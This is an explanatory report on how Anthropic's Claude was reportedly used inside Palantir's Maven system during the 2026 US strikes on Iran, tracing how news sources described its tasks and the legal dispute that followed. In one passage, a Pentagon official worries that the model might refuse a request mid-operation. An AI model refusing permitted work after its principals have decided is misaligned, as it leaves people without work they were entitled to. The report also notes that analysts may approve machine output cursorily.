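# What Claude Was Reported to Have Done in the US Strikes on Iran in 2026

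## The war, the targeting process and the software Claude ran in

Claude is a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. It is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers, summarises and reasons in words. In the first days of the US war on Iran in 2026, American news organisations reported that the US military was using Claude in the campaign. They and others soon credited it with particular jobs, from reading intelligence to picking targets. Judging those claims requires knowing how US forces normally choose what to bomb, and where a language model fits in the software they use to do it.

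### Operation Epic Fury

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, at 1:15 a.m. Eastern time on 28 February 2026. Israel attacked at the same time in a parallel operation, Roaring Lion. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day, including headquarters, missile sites, air defences and ships, according to the US military's account in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), issued on 8 April as a ceasefire began, counts over 13,000 targets in 38 days and more than 10,200 aircraft flights. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from Central Command (CENTCOM), the US military headquarters responsible for the Middle East, is dated two days earlier and gives the same total of targets. All of these are the US government's own counts. The average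 was roughly 340 targets a day, about a third of the first day's total. The categories that the White House lists, such as 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets, add up to about 7,500, so more than 5,000 targets are not described.

The ceasefire did not settle the war. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported that US and Iranian officials had announced a preliminary deal in mid-June. A month later, new US strikes and Iranian attacks had wrecked it, according to AP's *Trump backs away from plan to charge fees* (2026). In early December the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported no sign of a settlement. Most of the reporting about Claude concerns the opening days and weeks of the war.

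### How CENTCOM chooses targets

The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes how people at CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa, Florida, produce a list of things to strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* credits the description to the magazine's Shashank Joshi and breaks it into six steps:

1. A commander asks for options for a given scenario, such as bombing nuclear sites or toppling the government.
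2. The intelligence directorate, known as J2, builds a database of thousands of possible targets out of satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. The database includes "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and similar places.
3. A specialist, the weaponeer, matches each target with a munition: a bunker-buster for something buried, a GPS-guided bomb for an ordinary building.
4. Lawyers review the targets and advise the commander.
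5. The strategy and plans directorate, J5, turns all this into a war plan.
6. The operations directorate, J3, breaks the plan down into air tasking orders, the instructions to the units that will carry out the strikes. These usually look about two days ahead.

A former American commander told The Economist that a lawyer sets out the consequences of a strike but does not forbid it, and that the commander is "the ultimate lawyer".

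Much of the later argument about Claude concerns the second step, target identification, which means proposing that a place, object or person be considered for attack. The proposal still has to go to the weaponeer, the lawyer and the commander. The Economist reports that in both the American and the Israeli forces humans approve each target, except in extreme circumstances such as air defence against many incoming missiles. The six steps do not include battle damage assessment, which means judging after a strike what the weapon hit and with what effect.

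Planners have long used software to estimate the likely harm to civilians. It simulates blast, heat and fragments and lays the result over a map as a jagged shape, sometimes called a "splat". Targets could also come from outside Tampa. The Economist reported that Israeli planners astonished their American counterparts before the war by arriving with a "target bank" of thousands of Iranian sites, already matched with munitions.

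This account, which comes partly from former officers, describes how the process is meant to run. It does not record what CENTCOM's staff did on 28 February, including how carefully they carried out each step or how long they took over it.

### Maven

CENTCOM uses software called the Maven Smart System, or Maven, to speed this process up. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, built it. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI to military intelligence.

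According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the subject, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor wanted AI to go through drone video. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model for a demonstration, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain kind of object appeared. This persuaded Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, to approve Project Maven in April 2017. By the end of the year the team had software in the field in Somalia, where the special operators found it useless and disconnected it. They later accepted some of it, although more than half of its detections were still wrong.

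Google supplied some of Maven's early algorithms. Its employees protested in 2018 when they found out, and the company decided not to renew its contract, which ran until 2019. By Kraus's account, Maven's object recognition and the platform people work in have separate origins, although short histories tend to say that Palantir took over from Google. Google contributed algorithms that recognise objects, and a third company went on maintaining them after Google left, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Palantir built the platform, which displays the data, the video and the detections together. It competed for that job with rivals including the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, and its prototype won.

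In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether Maven, until then used for surveillance, could help aim weapons. It developed the system over a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied the exercises and concluded that the corps had matched the best artillery-firing efficiency in recent history with nearly two thousand fewer soldiers. In 2022 the corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on the busiest day, by Kraus's account.

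After that the platform spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to give access to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and said use rose sharply with the Iran war.

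The best public description of what a Maven user sees is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documentation. The user looks at a map that combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Earlier analysts had to consult several unconnected systems and sometimes carry printouts between them. The system marks possible targets in live video with a yellow box. When the user selects one, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

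Most of the gain seems to come from having all the data in one place. According to Manson's reporting, CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Cukor estimated that before such systems, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In an example from The Economist, someone in Iran writes on the messaging app Telegram that a missile launcher has just passed their house, and Maven matches the message with satellite data on radio emissions from Iranian military equipment.

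### Computer vision and language models

Two quite different kinds of AI work inside Maven, and news coverage often runs them together.

The older kind is computer vision, which finds objects in images and video. Developers usually train such a model on pictures from the field in which it will work, for a narrow task such as finding vehicles, counting people or spotting launchers. For each object, the model outputs a box with a label and a location. Computer vision produces the yellow boxes on the Maven screen, and human analysts are supposed to confirm or reject them.

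A language model learns from far broader material, including web pages, books and computer code, and people use it by writing ordinary sentences. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action, which are possible plans for a commander to choose from. He also said they can search thousands of detections from computer-vision models for patterns over time. The language model then works from a list of what another model has found in the images, so it doesn't need to process the images itself.

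The Economist reported that Claude is used "to some extent" inside Maven, but not for geospatial tasks such as identifying objects. The commercial versions of Claude can read images, so this describes how the Pentagon and Palantir set up the system, not what the model can do. According to CSIS, the government also split image and text work between agencies from 2022, with the geospatial agency producing the computer-vision models and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office managing Maven's text-based functions.

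*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, gives the one public estimate of what each kind of AI adds. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told her that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that language models raised it to five thousand. These figures describe capacity and rest on that official's word alone. By the government's own counts, the campaign in Iran averaged less than a tenth of the five thousand.

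### How Claude got in

Maven uses language models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects them to a customer's data and tools. Maven has no language model of its own. According to the Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed, AIP gives Maven's users a tool for analysing documents they upload (Maven Threads), a way to set up assistants with access to the organisation's own information (Maven Agent Studio), and a kit for building small functions that run on a language model without writing code (Maven Logic). All three need a language model to work.

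In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would provide Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Their announcement is more precise than later accounts about where Claude ran. The companies put the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AIP using SageMaker, an Amazon service for running AI models, and hosted them in Palantir's secure environment, "supported by AWS", Amazon's cloud business. Claude therefore ran on Amazon's cloud, in an environment that belonged to Palantir. An analyst's question would have stayed in that environment rather than going to the Claude service that the public uses. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, places Maven itself on Amazon's cloud as well.

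The environment was accredited at Impact Level 6. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* explains that systems at that level can hold information classified up to "secret", one step below top secret. The announcement therefore does not show that Claude had access to top-secret material, though a later arrangement could have provided it.

The announcement doesn't mention Maven either. It names AIP and lists uses such as processing large amounts of data, finding patterns and reviewing documents, but not targeting. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that Claude "was merged with the Maven technology" in late 2024. That may well be right, since Maven gets its language models through AIP, but at the time the companies confirmed only that Claude had been added to AIP.

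The Pentagon contracted with Anthropic directly the following July. Anthropic described the contract as a two-year agreement to build prototypes, some of them fine-tuned on the department's data, with a ceiling of $200 million. The customer was the Chief Digital and AI Office, which also looked after Maven's text functions. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir, and that government agencies were using Claude Gov, a set of models it had built for national security customers. That statement, made seven months before the war, is about as firm as the public evidence gets. It is less clear which version of Claude was available to Maven's users in February 2026.

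Anthropic's monopoly came from the classified networks rather than from its contract. RUSI notes that the Pentagon also signed up OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025, for $800 million across the four companies. A commercial customer of AIP can pick from a catalogue of models, but a classified network, a government computer network cleared to hold secret information, can run only what its owners have accredited and integrated. Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to complete that process. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying after the war had begun that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply switch on other models, because fitting one into those systems takes a lot of work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September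 he called this reliance a mistake. Michael was by then in open dispute with Anthropic and had little reason to flatter it, which makes him a good witness on this point. If anyone at CENTCOM used a leading language model inside Maven on 28 February, it was almost certainly Claude.

### From Claude to the commander

Put together, the parts make a chain:

Claude → AIP → Maven → analyst → commander

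A request starts with a person. An analyst working in Maven types a question, an AIP tool passes it to Claude along with whatever data the tool can reach, and Claude returns text. AIP carries the text back to the analyst's screen. The analyst may use it, correct it or ignore it, and the commander sees only what the staff send up. Claims about the war attach to different links:

| Link | What happens there | A claim that belongs there |
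|---|---|---|
| Claude | The model reads text and writes text | Claude summarised a set of reports |
| AIP | Palantir's layer gives the model data and tools | An assistant running on Claude searched a database |
| Maven | The platform merges data, shows detections and ranks weapons | Maven generated a target |
| Analyst | A person checks the output and passes it on or drops it | Staff planned a strike in minutes |
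| Commander | A person approves the strike | US forces struck 1,000 targets |

Maven is a platform with many components, most of which are not Claude, so a claim about Maven can be true without revealing much about Claude. The Economist is describing the whole platform when it writes that Maven can generate targets, work out the best weapon for each and assess the damage. CSIS lists generative AI as one of Maven's six baseline capabilities, alongside computer-vision detections and target management.

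Vincent Carchidi's *AI in Iran* (Forecast International, 2026) goes further and argues that Claude was an add-on that Maven could have done without. (The Defense One article on Claude and CENTCOM is largely the same text, so the two should count as one source.) His case rests partly on timing, since Maven's software for merging data and assessing damage is older than any large language model, and AIP was offering other models before Claude reached the classified networks. The Scarlet Dragon exercises also support him, because the results that impressed CSET came in 2023 and 2024, and Claude entered AIP only in November 2024.

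The other part of his case is weaker. Carchidi says that Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps to synchronise Maven's other modules, and he attributes this role to Joshi. The Economist's article says only that Claude is used to some extent and not for identifying objects. Carchidi concedes that how Claude synchronises the modules is unspecified and that his picture of Maven's structure is "somewhat speculative".

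Later events are consistent with Claude having been a replaceable part of the platform. After falling out with Anthropic and labelling it a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon began moving to other companies' models, and Michael said in September that all the Maven work had switched "months ago". BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Stan's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, who had praised the partnership in the 2024 announcement, said the replacement had had no operational impact. Sankar has a commercial interest in saying so, but the platform evidently kept working after the switch. Claude could still have done a great deal of work while it was in use.

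According to official descriptions, a person checks at every stage, but Manson's reporting suggests these checks can be cursory. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe to her what it was like to go through an algorithm's conclusions and agree with each in turn.

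## The first reports: the Wall Street Journal, Axios and CBS

Within about three days of the first strikes, three American news organisations reported that the US military was using Claude in the war. All three relied on anonymous sources for this, and only one named specific tasks that CENTCOM used Claude for.

### What each of them reported

The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) was the first report, out by 2:15 a.m. on 1 March, about a day after the bombing began. It opens by stating, without citing a source, that President Trump launched the attack "with the help of those very same tools", meaning Anthropic's. In the next sentence, it cites "people familiar with the matter", who confirmed that commands around the world, including CENTCOM, use Claude. They also said CENTCOM uses it for "intelligence assessments, target identification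 and simulating battle scenarios". CENTCOM declined to comment on the specific systems in its operation against Iran.

Read strictly, the sourced part describes the command's general practice at the end of February. It doesn't connect Claude to any particular strike or establish which of the three jobs, if any, Claude did on the first night. The claim about the attack may well have come from the same people, or it could be an inference from the fact that CENTCOM uses Claude and ran the attack. That inference would be reasonable, but it wouldn't establish how Claude helped.

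The Journal didn't mention Maven either. It named Palantir once, as one of the partners whose use of Claude would complicate a phase-out. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described Claude as deeply integrated into Maven in a Washington Post article on the ban, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*. A few days later, the Post made the same connection for the Iran campaign. The New York Times reported in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the Pentagon was also using Anthropic's technology separately from Palantir, to analyse imagery and other intelligence data under its $200 million pilot programme. So CENTCOM's staff could have done any of the Journal's three tasks inside Maven or outside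 it.

Axios (2026) reported in its morning newsletter of 1 March that the United States had used Claude "to support" Operation Epic Fury "yesterday", citing "sources familiar with the Pentagon's operations". This places Claude's use on the first day of the war, which the Journal's sourced sentences do not. But Axios was vaguer than the Journal about what Claude did. It named no task, and "support" could mean anything from proposing targets to editing a briefing.

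The third report, CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, cited two sources "familiar with the U.S. military's use of artificial intelligence" who confirmed that the military had used Claude for the attack over the weekend and was still using it. CBS credited the Journal with the original story and noted that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using Claude. CBS had published the report by 3 March, when Quesada (2026) recounted it in *U.S. Military Reportedly Used Anthropic's Claude AI During Iran Strikes*.

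Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CBS News that the department used Claude to synthesise documents and to make logistics and supply chains more efficient, among other tasks. He seems to have said this in an interview that CBS dates to Friday 27 February and Axios to the day before. Both dates are before the bombing began, so he was describing the department's use of Claude in general. His list does not include targeting, although "among other tasks" could cover it.

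The New York Times guide also cites two people "familiar with the technology" who said that US forces were using it as the war widened. Four news organisations therefore agree on the basic fact. It seems unlikely that all of them are wrong, though outsiders can't tell whether they spoke to different people. CBS News sounded less certain later in March. In its article *How the military is using AI in war*, sources said that AI programs including Anthropic's were "likely being deployed" against Iran, but the article ends by stating without qualification that the Pentagon was still using them there.

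The Journal is the only source for the three tasks. Axios and CBS did not confirm them, and the outlets that listed them later were mostly quoting the Journal, directly or second-hand.

The Journal's sources, described as "familiar with the matter", could have worked at Anthropic, CENTCOM or Palantir, and it would help to know which. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit, records as undisputed that the company cannot see the military's prompts to Claude and has no direct view of how the military uses it. An Anthropic employee might therefore have known what CENTCOM had set Claude up to do, but could have learned what an officer typed on 28 February only from somebody else. People at CENTCOM, and perhaps at Palantir, would have been better placed to know.

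### How "uses" became "used"

*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude AI During Iran Strike* (Haider, 2026), published at 2:15 a.m. on 1 March, cited the Journal's report within a few hours of its appearance but changed the present-tense "uses" to "was used". Because the story was about the strike, each of the three tasks now read as something Claude had done that night.

The next day, Attack of the Fanboy's *Pentagon keeps using Claude after Trump’s ban, and the timing raises eyebrows* (2026), which was based on an article in The Guardian, described the task as "target selection" rather than "target identification". In CENTCOM's process, identifying a target only starts the review, but "selection" sounds like the decision.

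On 4 March, in the Bloomberg column *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) quoted the Journal's list word for word and attributed it properly, but added the timing by writing that CENTCOM had used Claude for these things "during the strikes".

A day later, *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026), a George Washington University tip sheet offering journalists experts to interview, said Claude had helped the military "strike 1000 targets in the first 24 hours". The military gave that figure for its entire force, and the tip sheet cites no source for linking it to Claude. The tip sheet also notes that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude.

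*Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) also expanded Michael's remark about documents and logistics. It applied the remark to the war and reported what "Pentagon officials said" about summaries for analysts and supply gaps "across military operations", though Michael is the only such official it names.

Not every outlet made these changes. Newser's *Pentagon Got Help From Claude in Iran* kept the tasks in the present tense, as things the Pentagon has Claude do. Each change was minor, but someone who first read the story on 5 March could easily have concluded that several newsrooms had independently established that Claude chose targets on the opening day. In fact, they all relied on one list of tasks, from unnamed people, about what CENTCOM generally does.

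### Did the Pentagon confirm it?

In *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, published by Fortune on 5 March, Gioino (2026) mentions the Pentagon "confirming that Anthropic's Claude Opus was key to its preparations" for the strike on Iran. If true, this would settle much about Claude's role, but Gioino mentions it only in brackets, in an article about something else, and names no official, document or date.

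No original statement has surfaced. The Pentagon did issue a statement that day, quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), but the quoted words concern only Anthropic's status as a supplier. Fortune had been more careful two days earlier, when Angelo (2026), citing the Journal, wrote in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* that the military had "reportedly" used Claude. Later in March, CBS News was still reporting that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using AI tools.

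My best guess at the origin would be a slip over the word "confirm", which is speculation.

The Journal and CBS both used that verb for what their anonymous sources told them, and a hurried reader could mistake those sources for the Pentagon. The model name is also odd, because the first reports do not mention Opus and, according to the court record, the department had used Claude Gov through partners' platforms since March 2025. Without a statement to support it, the Fortune sentence adds nothing to the anonymous reports.

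The closest thing to an official acknowledgement came on 17 March. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, discussed how long it would take to start replacing the Anthropic products then in use in US operations in Iran. Stanley ran the office that held Anthropic's contract, so he was in a position to know. However, the reference to Iran is Bloomberg's paraphrase, and it does not specify what the products were used for.

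Other official statements are even broader. A Fox News headline reads *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, but "advanced AI tools" could equally describe the computer vision in Maven. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the federal appeals court, which wrote in April that the department began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The quoted passage does not list the operations.

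### Why Claude was running after the ban

The dispute behind the ban was about contract terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". By the California court's account, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that such surveillance was already illegal, that its own policies restricted autonomous weapons, and that no supplier should hold a veto over it. Relations worsened after Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's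 terms. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on the 26th.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, about nine and a half hours before the bombing began, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. In the same post, he gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase the products out and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and also wrote that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. CENTCOM was therefore not breaking any order by using Claude on 28 February, though many retellings treat what happened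 as defiance or muddle. Some civilian agencies moved much faster, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude at once.

The Pentagon needed the six months because it had no replacement for Claude ready. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael, speaking on a podcast in early March, said he realized this after the Maduro raid. He had wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next such operation. He said that when he raised this with Hegseth, it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership". He then went to OpenAI and xAI for alternatives, saying that he needed redundancy and wanted all the companies on the same terms.

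OpenAI announced its agreement on the evening of the ban, but installing a model in a classified system takes time. Stanley estimated on 17 March that even starting the transition would take more than a month. The ceasefire came on 8 April, so if he was right, Claude remained in use for the whole 38-day bombing campaign.

Anthropic also could not have changed Claude or switched it off, because a deployed model is static and the company cannot reach it. Michael had warned in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic might do either in the middle of a war, but the California court found no evidence that it had any means to do so. Replacing a deployed model means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it operationally.

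Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft with the comment "I think we are very close here". The judge found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which had called the company an unacceptable national security threat. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

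### Where Claude and the designation stand

Michael and Palantir's Shyam Sankar have both said that Claude is no longer in Maven. Vincent writes that Michael also told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Michael was defending his own department's decision and offered no measurements.

The timing of the change is less clear. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the military's classified systems had moved, with Maven among the earliest. But the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude had been actively used to analyse data as recently as the week before the BBC's October report, according to *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), hronika.info's Russian-language summary of that report. Both accounts could be true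 if the late use was in the remaining tenth of systems, but if it was in Maven, Michael was wrong. Either way, the Pentagon missed its original end-of-August target.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and a different court hears each case. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. The statute behind it concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Neither side disputed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

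On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 procurement law with broader wording. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. The absence of a kill switch did not help Anthropic, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military will need new versions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a supplier that openly holds its customer to agreed limits. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

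On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in mid-November. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

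## Intelligence assessments: searching and summarising reports

An intelligence assessment is an analyst's judgement about something they usually can't check for themselves, such as whether a missile brigade has left its base. It is based on reports, each containing information from one informant, intercept or satellite pass. The analyst finds the relevant reports, weighs them against each other, and writes down what is probably true and how confident they are.

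The Journal's anonymous sources listed "intelligence assessments" first among CENTCOM's uses for Claude, but did not explain which part of this work Claude did. The more detailed accounts describe Claude finding and summarising reports, which would leave the judgement to the analyst.

### Who attributes this work to Claude

The clearest account comes from an unnamed source whom CBS News described in March as "directly familiar with the military capabilities" of Claude. The source said Claude's main task was sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports to find patterns, summarise findings and bring up relevant information faster than a human analyst could. The same source said that people still drove the targeting process. The article doesn't name the source's employer. It was published in about the third week of the bombing and describes Claude's work in the present tense.

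Emil Michael's remark to CBS News about synthesising documents adds little here, since it concerned the department in general and didn't mention intelligence.

The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* says "the system" has tracked logistics and provided summaries of intelligence from the field. The system is Maven, and the line follows a sentence about the Pentagon adding Claude to it in late 2024, so it covers more than a year of use by the whole military. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, which relays the Post's article, attributes the line to public statements rather than to the three anonymous sources who talked to the Post about Iran.

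Several people have spoken on the record, but none of them connects Claude to a particular piece of intelligence work in this war. Two days before the bombing, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Claude was "extensively deployed" for uses such as intelligence analysis. In March, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis first among the ways it had supported "frontline warfighters". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said in a video on 11 March that AI tools were helping his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he didn't identify the tools.

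The Pentagon gave its fullest account in May. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said Maven can search vast libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries. The spokesperson also gave usage figures for the campaign, which may be the best evidence that language models were used heavily in it. Maven's peak daily use, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes), rose by 4,425 percent, to about 45 times its earlier level, and at one point reached roughly 20 billion tokens. According to CSIS, Anthropic had supplied Maven's language models up to that spring, so Claude probably accounted for much of this use.

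The total also hints at how people used it. Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy individual user, such as someone writing code with AI, uses up to 250,000 tokens a day. Twenty billion is 80,000 times that, and Maven had between 50,000 and 100,000 users at the time. It seems unlikely that nearly all of them were typing questions at that rate, so automated functions were probably feeding documents to the model in bulk. The figure covers every Maven user, not just CENTCOM's, and counts summaries together with everything else a language model did.

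The nearest thing to a public example from this war is a tool that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described in May. He says in Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) that a small team used AI "bots" to convert top-secret intelligence to the secret level and send it to aircraft crews in two or three seconds, where people had needed 20 to 30 minutes. But Conley didn't name the model, and the Palantir environment that housed Claude in 2024 was accredited only up to secret. The tool also passed on existing intelligence without assessing anything new.

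Searching and summarising reports is the most widely agreed of the jobs credited to Claude in Iran, and it fits the accounts of those who doubt the others. Carchidi, who argues in Defense One that Claude doesn't recommend targets, describes it as a sophisticated interface that simplifies the operator's tasks. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, writing in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* in November, calls it an additional "reasoning layer" within Maven. Searching and summarising would fit either description. CENTCOM's analysts very likely used Claude this way during the war, but it is not known how heavily they relied on it or whether any summary changed a decision. Nobody has published an assessment made with Claude for this war, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense any examples of what users had produced in Maven.

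### Threads, Agent Studio and Logic

All three AIP tools that CSIS lists for Maven suit this kind of work. Palantir also sells commercial versions and publishes manuals for them. The manuals use almost the same words as the Maven documents, so they are probably a fair guide to how the military versions work, although the settings may differ.

Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they upload. The manual for its commercial counterpart, Palantir's *AIP Threads*, suggests using it to pull key information out of intelligence reports and to summarise mission reports and operational plans. It needs no technical skill, as users drag in PDFs and ask their questions.

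Maven Agent Studio is for building assistants that other people can use. Each assistant has a fixed set of documents, data and tools, so an analyst starting a shift could question the same collection as the one who just left. Palantir has since renamed the commercial version. Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio* explains that these assistants can change data as well as read it.

With Maven Logic, the user builds a function that runs the model on each new item in the same way. For example, a function could summarise every field report as it arrives and fill in the date, place and unit. Palantir's *AIP Logic* says that such a function can either hold its database changes for a person to review or apply them automatically. If it applies them automatically, a machine-written summary could enter the record before anyone has read it. There is no public information on whether CENTCOM used Logic or, if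 it did, which setting it chose.

### From a question to an answer

When an analyst asks about a set of documents, the commercial tools go through roughly these steps:

1. The analyst picks the documents, or an assistant that already has some, and types a question. The tools search only material that this person has permission to read.
2. The software looks for relevant passages. In the default setup that Palantir's *Getting started* describes, it cuts each document into overlapping passages of 4,096 characters, or around 700 words. A separate model turns every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and does the same to the question. The software then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. For short documents, the analyst can skip this step and include the full text.
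3. The software pastes the chosen passages into the model's input, together with the question and some standing instructions. Palantir's *Retrieval context* notes that an assistant runs this search again with every new message.
4. The model writes an answer, with references to page numbers in the original documents.
5. The analyst opens the references and checks the answer against them.

In the second step, the software ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question. Unless somebody has built a different search, it ignores how old a passage is and how reliable its source was. The permissions in the first step control what the model can read, but not who sees its answer. A summary of a restricted report could therefore reach people who weren't allowed to open the report, unless the builder adds a separate marking to prevent it.

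In an invented example, an analyst wants to know whether missile launchers are still at a depot near the coast. She puts 60 reports into a thread, about 400 passages in all, and the software picks five. Two describe convoys leaving on 9 February, one is a satellite report from the 12th showing empty launch pads, one is an informant's message about a tunnel, and one is a 2019 description of the depot. Claude answers, with a page reference for each point, that the launchers have probably left and are now in a tunnel 15 kilometres to the north, next to a fuel store. She opens the informant's report and finds that he heard about the tunnel from a cousin. She keeps the conclusion that the launchers have probably left, marks the tunnel as unconfirmed and requests another satellite pass.

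Without the tool, she would have had to skim all 60 reports to find those five passages. She decided for herself to distrust the cousin, and she could do so only because she opened the report.

### The Spider's Web demonstration

In a public demonstration in June 2025, Kunaal Sharma of Anthropic had Claude use public sources to write reports on Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases at the start of that month. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* mentions it alongside several of Palantir's own demonstrations, which Wired had reported. In one of those, the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity. The analyst asks which unit it might be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion based on the pattern of equipment, which is closer to assessing intelligence than summarising it.

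Sharma's demonstration is good evidence that, eight months before the war, Claude could turn sources into something that looked like an intelligence report, but it is poor evidence about CENTCOM. Spider's Web had already happened and journalists had covered it at length, so the sources mostly agreed and anyone watching could check the result. An analyst in Tampa would have had contradictory classified fragments about events still under way. The demonstration also came from the company selling the model, which could choose a favourable subject.

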